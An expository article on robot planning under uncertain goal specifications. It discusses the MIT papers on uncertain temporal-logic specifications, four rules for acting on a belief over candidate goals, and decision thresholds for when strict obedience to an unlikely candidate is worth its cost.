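# Acting cautiously when the goal is uncertain: the cost of obeying the strictest candidate, and the case for asking

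## Candidate goals, beliefs and what "more restrictive" means

Planning is the branch of computer science and robotics that studies how a machine can choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Most work in the field assumes that the machine has been told exactly what the goal is, though it may not know the best route and its actions may fail. But people often provide only a few examples or one short sentence, and the machine has to act even though several different goals fit what they provide.

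A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology formalized this problem in two papers. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2020) asked what it could mean to satisfy an uncertain goal. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) added a teacher. The robot can show the teacher work that may not be acceptable, and the teacher judges whether it is.

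### One table, two candidates

The training paper contains a small example that is enough to introduce nearly all the vocabulary. A robot has a fork, a bowl and a plate within reach of a table. Suppose that it puts down one object at a time and that whatever it has put down stays there. A *specification* is a statement of what counts as doing the task acceptably, and the robot has two *candidates*, that is, two specifications it thinks may be the true one:

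- Candidate 1: never place the fork, place the bowl at some point, and do not place the bowl before the plate.
- Candidate 2: never place the fork, and place the bowl at some point.

The robot gives candidate 1 a probability of 0.3 and candidate 2 the remaining 0.7. Those two numbers are its *belief*.

An *execution* is one complete run of the task, from the bare table to the moment the robot stops. Each candidate accepts or rejects an execution as a whole. The final arrangement of the table is not enough to decide, because plate-then-bowl and bowl-then-plate leave the same two objects in the same places, and candidate 1 accepts only the first. "Non-Markov" in the title of the training paper means that the current state of the table does not contain all the information needed to judge the task.

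A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent (here the robot) does in each situation. For example, one policy is to fetch the plate when the table is bare, fetch the bowl when only the plate is on the table, and stop when both are. Some of a policy's choices may be random, so one policy can produce many executions.

With three objects there are sixteen possible executions, counting different orders separately and including the one in which the robot does nothing. Eleven of them involve the fork, and both candidates rule those out. The other five divide as follows.

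| Execution | Candidate 1 (0.3) | Candidate 2 (0.7) | Probability that the run is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | accepts | accepts | 1.0 |
| Bowl only | rejects | accepts | 0.7 |
| Bowl, then plate | rejects | accepts | 0.7 |
| Plate only | rejects | rejects | 0 |
| Nothing | rejects | rejects | 0 |

The last column adds up the probabilities of the candidates that accept the run. This total can mislead if the list of candidates leaves out what the host wants. For example, neither candidate allows for the host wanting a fork, so if the host does want one, the robot will be certain of something false, whatever probabilities it gives the two.

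### Restrictiveness is inclusion

One candidate is *more restrictive* than another if it accepts only some of the executions that the other accepts. Candidate 1 accepts a single execution, plate then bowl. Candidate 2 accepts that execution and two more, so candidate 1 is the restrictive candidate and candidate 2 the permissive one. A robot that satisfies candidate 1 therefore also satisfies candidate 2.

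The training paper reverses this in one sentence, where it says that any execution satisfying candidate 2 also satisfies candidate 1. Placing only the bowl is a counterexample. The reversal looks like a slip, because a page later Shah and colleagues call candidate 1 more restrictive and correctly explain that placing the plate and then the bowl also satisfies the specification of just placing the bowl.

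The planning paper uses the same pair of candidates with the same probabilities, but with a danger to avoid and two places to visit instead of the fork, plate and bowl. The inclusion saves some computation. To track both candidates at once, a planner could list every combination of progress on candidate 1 and progress on candidate 2, which gives twelve. Shah and colleagues find that only five are reachable. For example, a run cannot satisfy candidate 1 and violate candidate 2.

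Adding a rule to a specification either shrinks the set of runs it accepts or leaves the set unchanged, so candidate 1, which is candidate 2 plus a rule about the plate, is at least as restrictive as candidate 2. But a longer list of rules does not make one specification more restrictive than another if the rules are different. Accepting fewer runs is not enough for inclusion either, because the other candidate must also accept those runs. Restrictiveness does not depend on probability. In the table example the permissive candidate is more likely, but the planning paper also considers a belief whose strictest candidate is the most probable, and there the agent has no real dilemma.

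### Always, eventually, until

The 2020 papers express their candidates in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977, and engineers use it to state what a program or a machine must do. It combines ordinary true-or-false statements, such as "the bowl is on the table", with operators that refer to time. Three of them matter here. "Always", written G for "globally", means that a statement holds at every moment from now on. "Eventually", written F, means that a statement holds now or at some later moment. "Until", written U, means that one statement holds up to the moment when a second becomes true, and that the second does become true at some point.

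Candidate 1 then looks like this, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and":

G ¬Fork ∧ F Bowl ∧ (¬Bowl U Plate)

From left to right, the parts of the formula mean that the fork is never on the table, the bowl is eventually on the table, and the bowl stays off the table until the plate is on it. Candidate 2 is the same formula without the last bracket.

A planner can update such a formula during the run by removing the parts the robot has already satisfied. If the robot places the plate first, the "until" clause is satisfied and candidate 1 reduces to "never the fork, and eventually the bowl", which is the same as candidate 2. From then on, the robot's uncertainty makes no difference to what it should do. If the robot places the bowl first, candidate 1 has permanently failed, while candidate 2 requires only that the robot leave the fork alone. The candidates therefore differ only over the first object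 the robot picks up.

Real tasks have more clauses of the same kinds. In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues built every candidate from three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the agent must eventually complete, and orderings between subtasks. Their test task was setting a dinner table with eight pieces and a centrepiece. Their longer journal version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), gives the task's true specification: the demonstrator's wrists never come too close to the centrepiece, every piece the meal calls for ends up on the table, and the large plate goes down before the small plate, which goes down before the bowl. With a template like this, learning the task amounts to deciding which clauses belong in the formula. Two candidates that differ by one doubtful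 clause are then related in the same way as the two in the earlier table example.

### Nested, overlapping and conflicting candidates

Candidates are *nested* if they can be ordered so that each accepts a subset of what the next accepts. The two table-setting candidates are nested. A list of nested candidates always has a strictest member, which the agent can obey if the task allows it.

Candidates can also *overlap*. For example, one candidate might be "no fork, and the bowl at some point" and another "no fork, and the plate at some point". Placing only the bowl satisfies only the first, placing only the plate satisfies only the second, and placing both without a fork satisfies both. The planning paper has a version with three candidates. An agent starts in the middle of a square and can move to any corner. It must avoid one corner and visit one of the other three, but it is unsure which,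 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. It can satisfy all three candidates by visiting all three corners, but it is then in effect following a fourth specification, more restrictive than any on its list. As in the nested case, there is a safe course, but it is stricter than what anyone may have wanted.

When candidates are *in conflict*, no execution satisfies them all. The simplest example is "never place the fork" and "place the fork at some point". In the planning paper's example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 each require a visit to one corner and forbid another, while a third, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to the forbidden corner. An agent can satisfy either the two unlikely candidates or the likely one. It cannot resolve the conflict by playing it safe, so it has to choose which candidates to leave unsatisfied.

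### Where the doubt comes from

Demonstrations are the source that the MIT group studied most. A learner watches somebody set a table and sees the dishes go down before the cutlery. As Shah and colleagues remark in the planning paper, this could be a coincidence or it could be a social convention, and a handful of examples may not settle which. The list of explanations is also very long. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, name the infinite number of possible tasks as one of the reasons why learning such specifications is hard. They do report a search method that, for one class of tasks, identifies a task from only one or two expert demonstrations, so scarce data need not leave a learner helpless. (Which way demonstrations push the belief is a separate matter, and they do push it.)

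Instructions in ordinary language also leave gaps. For example, "Put a bowl out for the soup" does not mention plates. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) deals with a robot that receives such an instruction in a place it has never seen and has to infer what would count as success from the wording and from what it observes. Experts are a third source, and two of them can be perfectly clear and still disagree. The planning paper gives the example of two culinary experts with firm, opposite views on the order of dishes and cutlery. A probability then looks more like a weight given to a person's opinion than a measure of ignorance about a single fact, though the mathematics is the same in both cases.

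The uncertainty discussed so far is about the goal. Robots also face uncertainty about the world, which needs a different remedy. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (Taheri and Aksaray, 2025) describes a robot whose task is "first go to region 1, then go to region 2". The robot knows its task but has only probabilities for the exact locations of the two regions, so it replans as it goes.

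The planning paper's dinner-table experiment includes both kinds of doubt. There was doubt about the world because each attempt to place an object in the simulation had an 80% chance of success. There was doubt about the goal because the robot's belief, formed from 30 demonstrations, was spread over 25 candidate formulas. The true formula was on the list, but only as the fourth most likely. If a placement fails, the robot can see that the piece is missing and try again. But if it places every piece and breaks an ordering rule it had thought unlikely, the finished table looks correct, so the robot can't detect the mistake. Evidence about the goal has to come, directly or indirectly, from the people who set it.

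The line between uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the world is not perfectly sharp. *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* treats uncertainty about what counts as success and about which physical interactions the task requires as coupled parts of one problem. A robot can look around a room and learn something about what its owner meant, but it cannot tell from looking at a bowl whether the plate was supposed to come first.

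When a single specification is known, a run either satisfies it or fails to. Shah and colleagues point out in the planning paper that satisfying a belief over several specifications has no such settled meaning, and they propose four rules for choosing what to do. In the table example, putting down the plate and then the bowl satisfies both candidates, so a robot designed only to avoid being wrong will do that every time. But the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plate being optional. It could bring only the bowl and risk being wrong, or it could hold up the bowl and ask.

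## How different rules act on the same belief

A robot that gives "plate before bowl" a probability of 0.3 can't decide how to set the table from that probability alone. It also needs a rule for turning its belief into a score for each execution, so that it can look for the policy with the highest average score. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019), the preprint of the planning paper, proposes four such rules. They lead to the same behaviour for some beliefs and different behaviour for others.

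### The four rules

Each rule starts from whether an execution e satisfies a candidate goal φ. Let v(e, φ) be 1 if it does and −1 if it does not, and let P(φ) be the probability the agent gives to φ.

Under the *most likely* rule, the agent finds the candidate with the highest probability, φ*, and ignores the rest:

score(e) = v(e, φ*)

Under *maximum coverage*, the agent tries to satisfy as many candidates as it can. Every candidate has one vote, whatever its probability:

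score(e) = Σ v(e, φ), over all candidates

The *belief-weighted* rule gives each candidate a vote in proportion to its probability:

score(e) = Σ P(φ) · v(e, φ), over all candidates

The *chance-constrained* rule adds a risk level, δ, which stands for the largest probability of failure that the designer will tolerate. The agent takes candidates in order of probability, starting with the likeliest, until their total reaches at least 1 − δ. It drops the others and weighs only the ones it has kept:

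score(e) = Σ P(φ) · v(e, φ), over the candidates kept

The 2020 papers call the belief-weighted rule "minimum regret", which can be confused with minimax regret, a well-known rule in decision theory. An agent's regret is the gap between the result it gets and the best result it could have had if it had known the true candidate. The best possible result under each candidate is fixed, so maximizing average satisfaction also minimizes average regret, and in that sense the name is accurate. Minimax regret instead makes the *largest* regret as small as possible, regardless of how likely each candidate is.

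With the fork, the bowl and the plate, and with candidate 1 at 0.3 and candidate 2 at 0.7, the scores come out like this:

| Execution | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Belief-weighted | Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, then bowl | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Bowl only | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Any run that puts down the fork | −1 | −2 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The bowl alone scores 0.4 under the belief-weighted rule because candidate 2 adds 0.7 and candidate 1 subtracts 0.3. In the training paper, Shah and colleagues convert such a score into a probability by adding 1 and halving the result, so 0.4 becomes a 0.7 chance that the run is acceptable, as in the earlier table. A robot that follows this rule therefore maximizes its chance of doing something acceptable, as long as the true candidate is on its list.

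Under the most likely rule, both runs score 1, so the robot may take the plate out or leave it in the cupboard. The chance-constrained rule at δ = 0.3 produces the same tie, because candidate 2 alone reaches the required total probability of 0.7. At any smaller δ, the robot must also satisfy candidate 1, so the plate becomes compulsory again.

Shah and colleagues recommend different rules for different applications. They recommend the belief-weighted rule for candidates inferred from demonstrations. If a belief has a few likely candidates and a long tail of unlikely ones, they suggest the most likely or the chance-constrained rule to save computation. They reserve maximum coverage for cases where the candidates come from different experts and the aim is to satisfy as many of them as possible. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), a short workshop version of the same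 work, gives the example of a driver on a narrow country road who cannot obey every traffic rule but should still obey as many as possible.

If two entries on the list differ only in a trivial clause, counting gives two votes to what is really one opinion. That may be tolerable when each entry belongs to a different expert. It is harder to defend when a learning algorithm produced the list, since such a list can contain many near-copies of the same formula.

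### Why a tiny probability is enough

When the candidates are nested, a robot that follows the belief-weighted rule will choose the restrictive policy even if it thinks the strict candidate very unlikely. The MIT papers show this in examples. The general argument is short and has three premises:

1. The candidates are nested, and the strictest of them has some probability p greater than zero.
2. The agent has a policy that is certain to satisfy the strictest candidate.
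3. Nothing affects the score except which candidates accept the run.

The probabilities add up to 1 and no v is larger than 1, so no run can score more than 1. The agent can produce a run that the strictest candidate accepts (second premise), and every other candidate accepts that run too (first premise), so it scores exactly 1. If the strictest candidate rejects a run, that candidate's contribution changes from +p to −p, and the run scores at most 1 − 2p. A policy that sometimes produces such runs therefore averages below 1. Nothing can make up the difference (third premise), so only policies that satisfy the strictest candidate every time get the top score.

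The size of p makes no difference to the choice. The bowl alone scores 0.4 when p is 0.3, 0.98 when p is 0.01, and 0.999998 when p is one in a million, but the robot fetches the plate in every case.

The argument holds even if the candidates are not nested, as long as one run can satisfy all of them. A robot with a long list will therefore obey every restriction on it, however improbable, if it can obey them all together. The chance-constrained rule partly fixes this by removing the least probable candidates before planning starts.

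The second premise is the easiest to violate. Suppose that fetching the plate first is risky, perhaps because the robot might drop it and leave broken china on the table. The strict run then succeeds with probability s and satisfies neither candidate if it fails, so its average score is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Bringing only the bowl, which the robot can always place, scores 0.4. The robot should therefore bring only the bowl if s is below 0.7.

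More generally, with two candidates like these, the robot switches when s falls below 1 − p. A strict candidate with a probability of 0.01 therefore governs only a robot that is at least 99% sure of managing the strict run. The claim that the strict candidate governs "however small" its probability holds for robots that never fail, but is much weaker for robots that sometimes do.

The consequences of a failure matter a good deal. If the plate slips back onto the shelf and the robot can still bring the bowl, trying the plate first doesn't lower the score, because the robot still has the 0.7 chance of acceptance it would have had with the bowl alone. The planning paper's dinner-table simulation was forgiving in this way, since the robot could repeat a failed placement. Even when both plans are risky, the strict one can score higher. Suppose each placement works with probability 0.8 and one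 dropped piece ruins everything. Plate-then-bowl is then acceptable with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, compared with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the bowl alone.

The third premise fails as soon as time or effort counts. Even a standard discount on later rewards can make it fail. Shah and colleagues used a discount of 0.95 per step in one of their small experiments. Plate-then-bowl takes one step more than the bowl alone, so it is worth 0.95, against 1 − 2p for the bowl alone. The plate is still compulsory at p = 0.3, but it isn't worth the extra step once p drops below 0.025.

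That threshold comes from a number that engineers usually choose to help the learning algorithm, and they can choose it without considering how much a wasted trip to the cupboard matters. If the designer wants wasted trips to count, it would be better to score them explicitly.

### Four kinds of belief

Shah and colleagues compare the rules on four kinds of belief, which they illustrate with the agent that moves between the corners of a square. They call the dangerous corner T0 and the other three W0, W1 and W2. The table gives the behaviour the formulas imply in each case.

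| Belief | Most likely | Maximum coverage | Belief-weighted | Chance-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, strictest candidate likeliest | strict | strict | strict | strict |
| Nested, most permissive candidate likeliest | permissive | strict | strict | strict at low δ, looser as δ rises |
| Overlapping: W0 (0.4), W1 (0.25), W2 (0.35) | W0, others optional | all three corners | all three corners | W0 and W2 at δ = 0.3, W1 optional |
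| In conflict: 0.05 and 0.15 against 0.8 | W2 | W0 and W1, never W2 | W2 | W2 |

The rules agree in the first row. *Notions of Safety with Uncertain Specifications* (Shah and Shah, 2019), a poster from the same workshop, gives an example in which the strictest candidate is to visit three places in a fixed order, with a probability of 0.8. Visiting all three in any order has a probability of 0.15, and visiting just the first place has 0.05. Visiting the places in the fixed order satisfies all three candidates, and it is also the most likely candidate.

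The poster repeats the same numbers for the second kind of belief, but they cannot be right there because the permissive candidate is supposed to be the likely one. Swapping 0.8 and 0.05 gives an example that fits. The belief-weighted scores are then 1.0 for the ordered tour, 0.9 for a tour in another order, and 0.6 for visiting only the first place. The agent makes the ordered tour, though it thinks there is only a 1 in 20 chance that anybody wants the order.

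With the swapped numbers, the chance-constrained agent keeps all three candidates while δ is below 0.05. From 0.05 it drops the fixed order, and from 0.2 it keeps only the visit to the first place. So the agent becomes less strict as its risk tolerance, δ, rises. The preprint and the workshop paper both wrongly say that the agent relaxes as risk tolerance decreases, since a smaller δ in the formula forces the agent to keep more candidates.

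When the candidates overlap, the rules differ in how much extra work they require. The most likely rule requires a visit to W0 and makes the other two corners optional. Maximum coverage and the belief-weighted rule both require all three corners, and in the experiment the trained agents visited them in every possible order. At a risk level of 0.3, the chance-constrained agent must satisfy candidates whose probabilities total at least 0.7. Visiting W0 and W2 brings the total to 0.75, so the agent can drop the remaining candidate, which has probability 0.25 and requires W1. This saves one visit but leaves a 25% chance that the true goal included W1.

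In the conflict case, counting candidates and weighting them by probability favor different runs. The likely candidate requires a visit to W2, and the two unlikely ones forbid it. Visiting W0 and W1 satisfies two of the three candidates, so the maximum-coverage rule selects that run. But those two candidates have a combined probability of only 0.2, so the agent believes the run is wrong with probability 0.8. The run's belief-weighted score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a visit to W2 scores +0.6.

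The preprint and the workshop paper mistakenly print the same formula for both of the unlikely candidates (avoid T0, avoid W2, visit W1). The surrounding text refers to visiting "either W1 or W0", and the poster, which numbers the places differently, names two different places. With the misprint corrected, one candidate requires visiting W1 and the other requires visiting W0, so the agent can satisfy both candidates by visiting both places.

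The conflict case also shows that the chance-constrained rule, despite its name, does not always keep the probability of failure within δ. At δ = 0.1, the agent has to keep the candidates with probabilities 0.8 and 0.15, because 0.8 alone falls short of 0.9. No run satisfies both, so the best the agent can do is go to W2, with a failure probability of 0.2, twice the level the designer asked for. The risk level δ determines which candidates the agent considers, but it limits the actual risk only if the agent can satisfy all the candidates it has kept.

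### A red door and a red window

A similar agent appears in a post by an AI safety researcher, Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*. Training has taught it to go through a maze to a red door, which was always the only red object there. Now it finds itself in a maze where the only door is blue and the only red thing is a window. Was the goal to reach a door, or to reach something red? (A third candidate, "reach a red door", has no bearing on what to do, since this maze contains none.)

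The agent can satisfy both of the goals that are still possible by going to the blue door and the red window. The order depends on the layout of the maze and the two probabilities. So far this is the same as the three-corner case, and the belief-weighted answer is to satisfy every possible goal.

The agent also can't tell whether the reward was for *reaching* the place or for *staying* there, because in training the episode ended as soon as it reached the red door. Armstrong therefore adds two less likely candidates, a reward for every turn spent next to a door and a reward for every turn spent next to a red object. Once the agent has been to both places and the episode has not ended, it has either satisfied the candidates about reaching or learned that they were wrong, so only the candidates about staying still matter. Since it can't be in both places at once, it should go to the place that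 the likelier candidate rewards and stay there permanently.

A small difference in probability can decide which goal an agent pursues. In an earlier post, *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) describes a robot that assigns a 50.1% probability to earning a point for each turn on the left square and 49.9% to the points being on the right. Its best policy is to go left and never leave. When two goals exclude each other like this and are equally easy to pursue, weighing them by probability leads to the same policy as following the more likely one.

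Armstrong defends the policy even to someone who wants the robot on the right. Before anyone knows which goal will turn out likelier, that person should agree that the robot ought to back the likelier one, since a robot that moves back and forth wastes turns on the square in between. This defence is fair only if the true goal has an equal chance of being the likelier one, and Armstrong says that this often fails. For instance, if a learner penalizes complicated goals and the true goal is complicated, the learner will give it too low a probability. On a nested list this would not matter for a strict candidate, which the agent obeys at any probability above zero, but when goals conflict the agent ignores the true goal altogether.

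Armstrong's examples include graded rewards, which can make a compromise the best choice, whereas in the MIT papers a run either satisfies a candidate or does not. Suppose another square is worth 0.7 per turn if the left-hand goal is the true one and 0.5 if the right-hand goal is. At the same 50.1% belief, staying on it earns about 0.60 per turn on average, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot should choose the compromise. Diminishing returns can also favor a compromise. If each further turn at the door is worth a little less than the last, the agent does best to alternate between the door and the window. If the designer tells the agent only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", the agent cannot plan for a compromise.

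Rohin Shah, who is not one of the MIT authors, objected in a reply to the 2019 post that all this assumes the agent cannot learn more about its goal. If it can, he wrote, optimizing either the most likely goal or the average is almost always worse. Armstrong agreed. The objection also applies to the four rules, because nothing that happens during the run changes P(φ).

Armstrong's maze agent is also idealized in a more basic way, because it has a list of candidate goals and weighs them. Agents produced by ordinary training may do nothing of the kind. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which researchers trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. When the choice was ambiguous, the agents tended to follow colour over shape. The researchers traced this to the particular colour channel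 through which an agent had learned to detect its goal, and found that retraining by the same procedure, with only the randomness changed, could reverse the preference. Such an agent goes to the window or the door because of an accident of training, and someone would have to build in uncertainty about the goal to make it visit both.

### Turning a belief into an ordinary planning problem

The MIT group translates the whole belief into a Markov decision process, the standard form of planning problem in this field. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward that depends only on the current state. Many algorithms can solve such problems. But in the table example, the reward depends on the order of the placements, which the current state of the table does not show.

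The remedy is to give the agent a memory of exactly the right size. For each candidate, the planner works out every stage that the formula can reach as the robot makes progress. Candidate 1 has four stages:

- the robot has done nothing relevant yet;
- the plate is down and the bowl is still to come;
- both are down in the right order, and only the ban on the fork remains;
- the candidate has failed.

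Candidate 2 has only three stages, because it has none for the plate. The planner tracks both candidates together, through the five combinations that can occur. At the start, both candidates are untouched. After the plate, both are waiting for the bowl. The other three combinations are endings. Under the belief-weighted rule, the reward from the table above is 1.0 if both candidates are satisfied, 0.4 if only candidate 2 is satisfied, and −1.0 if both fail. A different rule changes the rewards and can also leave the planner fewer candidates to track.

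In the last step, the planner pairs each of these combinations with each physical state of the table. Three objects can be on or off the table in eight ways, so there are at most 8 × 5 = 40 states. This leaves an ordinary planning problem, in which the policy and the reward depend only on the table and the memory.

Two details of the translation affect what the agent does. It gives an undecided candidate 0, where the original formula gives it −1, and it gives a reward only once every candidate is decided. A robot that puts down the plate and then waits forever therefore receives 0, although both candidates would reject the run if it stopped there. The method also covers only formulas built from requirements that a finite run can prove broken, like "never the fork", and requirements that a finite run can prove fulfilled, like "the bowl at some point". It leaves out endlessly repeated tasks,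 such as visiting the kitchen again and again, because no finite run can settle whether the robot has fulfilled them. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) expresses this common type of robot task by putting "always" in front of "eventually".

The problem with the method is that the planner may face up to kⁿ combinations of stages if each of n candidates has k stages. With 25 candidates and three stages each, that is about 850 billion combinations, not counting the states of the table. The real number is far lower when candidates are related, since progress on one is usually progress on another. Shah and Shah's workshop paper gives an example with the candidates "a and b, each at some point" and "b at some point". They have four and two stages, which makes eight combinations, but only four can occur. The planner never has to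 list the impossible ones, because it starts from the initial combination and adds only those it can reach from there.

Unrelated candidates do not simplify planning in this way. If each of n candidates requires a visit to a different place, the planner has to distinguish 2ⁿ combinations of visited and unvisited places. Even with candidates this simple, twenty of them produce more than a million combinations. The amount of computation needed to plan from temporal-logic formulas is a general concern in the field, and Tumova and colleagues warn that it can grow quickly with the size of the system and the complexity of the requirements.

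For the robot that had to set a dinner table with eight pieces, the 25 candidates produced 3,025 reachable combinations. The pieces can be on or off the table in 256 ways, which gives 774,400 states. Shah and colleagues sped up the learning by using the fact that the memory follows fixed rules and only the physical world is uncertain. Each time the simulated robot tried to place a piece, the algorithm worked out what the result would have meant for every possible state of the memory and updated all of them.

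Dropping candidates shrinks the problem much further. The most likely rule needs 193 combinations for the same task. The chance-constrained rule keeps four candidates and needs 449 combinations at δ = 0.1, and keeps three and needs 353 at δ = 0.3. The poster gives the probabilities of the four likeliest candidates as 0.28, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.20, which leaves about 6% of the belief for the other twenty-one. Most of the 3,025 combinations are needed only to cover that 6%. But the planning paper ranks the true specification fourth likeliest (the poster ranks it third), and if it is fourth, a planner with δ = 0.3 drops it.

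## What strictness costs when the looser goal was meant

Suppose the host wanted only the bowl. The robot still fetches the plate first and gets the top score, just as it would if the host had wanted the plate. A pass-or-fail objective measures only which candidate goals a run satisfies, so the robot's calculation includes no penalty for the trip to the cupboard, even if the host is waiting for soup. Without that penalty, a more accurate belief about the goal won't prevent the unnecessary trip unless it rules out the strict candidate completely.

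In the training paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if only the bowl mattered, the robot's policy "would be detrimental to the flexibility of the system". They propose asking the teacher rather than changing the score.

### What the robot gives up

Most obviously, strictness rules out acceptable ways to do the task. Candidate 2 accepts three runs, and the strict policy uses only one of them. On a bigger table, eight pieces can be placed in 40,320 orders, and needlessly requiring the fork to go before the knife rules out half of them.

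Researchers who build controllers automatically from specifications call a controller more permissive if it leaves more options open. *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* (2023) describes two ways to compare controllers. The first is to check whether one controller allows everything that another allows and more, which is the same inclusion that orders nested candidates. The second is to assign a penalty to each option that a controller rules out, as *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) does. Penalties measure how much the difference matters, which inclusion doesn't, but somebody has to decide what each lost option is worth.

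A needless rule can also waste time or effort, for example when a robot takes the long way round a carpet that its owner would have let it cross. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) compares agents that learned to gather materials and build things in a grid world. Some agents had to follow one particular plan, while others could follow any plan that reached the goal. The paper proves that the freer agent's best policy is never worse than the restricted agent's, because the freer agent can always follow the single plan if it is the quickest.

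On one of the researchers' maps, the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, and the gem was quicker. The unrestricted agent and an agent that had to collect the gem both took 60 steps. An agent that had to reach the gold by a rope bridge took 63, and one that had to use an iron bridge still could not complete the task after 10 million training steps. How much a restriction hurts performance therefore depends on where it sends the agent, and it may not hurt at all. The less restricted agents also learned more slowly in all three tasks they tried, so a restriction may help an agent that has little time to train.

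The difference can be much larger than three steps. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, planned flights for a quadrotor drone through a maze. Five demonstrations had shown that there were five obstacles but gave little information about their size. The drone's control effort was 6.29 with a planner that avoided every place an obstacle might be. It averaged 1.28 with a policy that weighed the possibilities and replanned as it flew, and 5.51 with a planner that optimistically explored a likely dead end. Some of the saving came from the drone's sensors, which could detect obstacles within two metres, so it may not carry over to doubts about the goal.

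Strictness can also stop a robot from continuing when something gets in its way. *Distill* (2026) discusses people who program a robot step by step and include more detail than it needs. If the program sends the robot to the laundry room for a mop that somebody has moved, the robot has to work out which steps it may change, and it gets stuck if it treats every step as a requirement. By contrast, *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) describes a robot that learned a specification with several acceptable ways to reach a charging station. When another agent got in the way, the planner could stay closer to the preferred way of doing the task, at a cost to the robot of 47, or accept a less preferred way at a cost of 12.

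In the worst case, no plan satisfies every possible constraint, and the robot cannot do the task at all. Chou and colleagues think this happens in most realistic settings, because a few demonstrations leave so many constraints possible. In another of their examples, a drone carrying a load of uncertain weight past obstacles of uncertain size could not respect every possible limit and still reach the goal within the 30 time steps allowed. Their policy flew the drone over all the possible obstacles and risked exceeding a limit on the controls. It averaged 0.54 violations, compared with 9.10 for an optimistic planner.

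The belief-weighted rule does not cause this kind of total failure. If there is no plate in the house, candidate 1 fails whatever the robot does, so bringing only the bowl becomes the best available run. The robot fails completely only if its designer made the strict candidate a hard requirement or trained the robot only for the strict route.

### Putting the cost into the objective

A designer can account for all these losses by penalizing needless strictness. Suppose there are two nested candidates, and let p be the probability that the strict one is true. Let D be the loss if the robot violates the strict candidate when it is true, and let c be the loss if the robot obeys it needlessly.

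| | Strict candidate true (p) | Permissive candidate true (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot obeys the strict candidate | 0 | c |
| Robot does only what the permissive one requires | D | 0 |

The strict policy has an expected loss of (1 − p)c, and the permissive policy has an expected loss of pD. Strictness pays if

(1 − p)c < pD

Adding pc to both sides gives c < p(c + D), so the condition becomes

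p > c / (c + D)

If D is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. At p = 0.3 the robot should fetch the plate, because its expected loss is 0.7 if it fetches the plate and 3 if it doesn't. At p = 0.05 the expected loss is 0.95 for fetching the plate and 0.5 for leaving it in the cupboard, so the robot should leave it.

| D | c | Strictness pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
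| 100 | 1 | 1/101 (about 0.01) |
| 10 | 1 | 1/11 (about 0.09) |
| 10 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 10 | 10/11 (about 0.91) |

Only the ratio of D to c matters, so multiplying both by ten changes nothing. The first row is the pass-or-fail case, where c is zero and any probability above zero is enough. This is why the robot fetched the plate even when it thought the odds were one in a million.

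Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* presents Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, which compares the expected utility of treating and not treating. In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, the threshold is l/(l + b), where l is what a healthy patient loses from treatment and b is what an ill patient gains. The cost of the treatment adds to l and reduces b.

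The trip to the cupboard works the same way if it takes the same effort whether or not the host wanted the plate. If k is that effort and V is the full loss from a violation, then c is k, D is V − k, and the threshold simplifies to k/V. In the earlier example with discounted rewards, the extra step lowered the score by 0.05 and a violation lowered it by 2, from +1 to −1, so the threshold was 0.025.

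The chance-constrained rule already implicitly weighs violations against needless strictness. With two candidates, of which the strict one is less likely, the rule drops the strict candidate when p is at most δ, so δ plays the same role as c/(c + D). Setting δ to 0.1 treats a violation as nine times as bad as needless strictness, while 0.3 treats it as only two and a third times as bad. The correspondence is rough for longer lists of candidates, but it is still worth checking before choosing 0.3 because it sounds moderate.

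Repetition can raise the threshold a lot. Suppose the host never mentions an unneeded plate but complains the first time a needed one is missing, after which the robot always brings it. Over N dinners, needless strictness then loses Nc, while the permissive policy still risks losing D only once. The threshold becomes Nc/(Nc + D). With D = 10 and c = 1, that is 1/2 for ten dinners and 10/11 for a hundred. This argument for boldness depends on somebody noticing the mistake and on everyone being able to live with it, so it fails if the first violation burns the house down, however many dinners would have followed.

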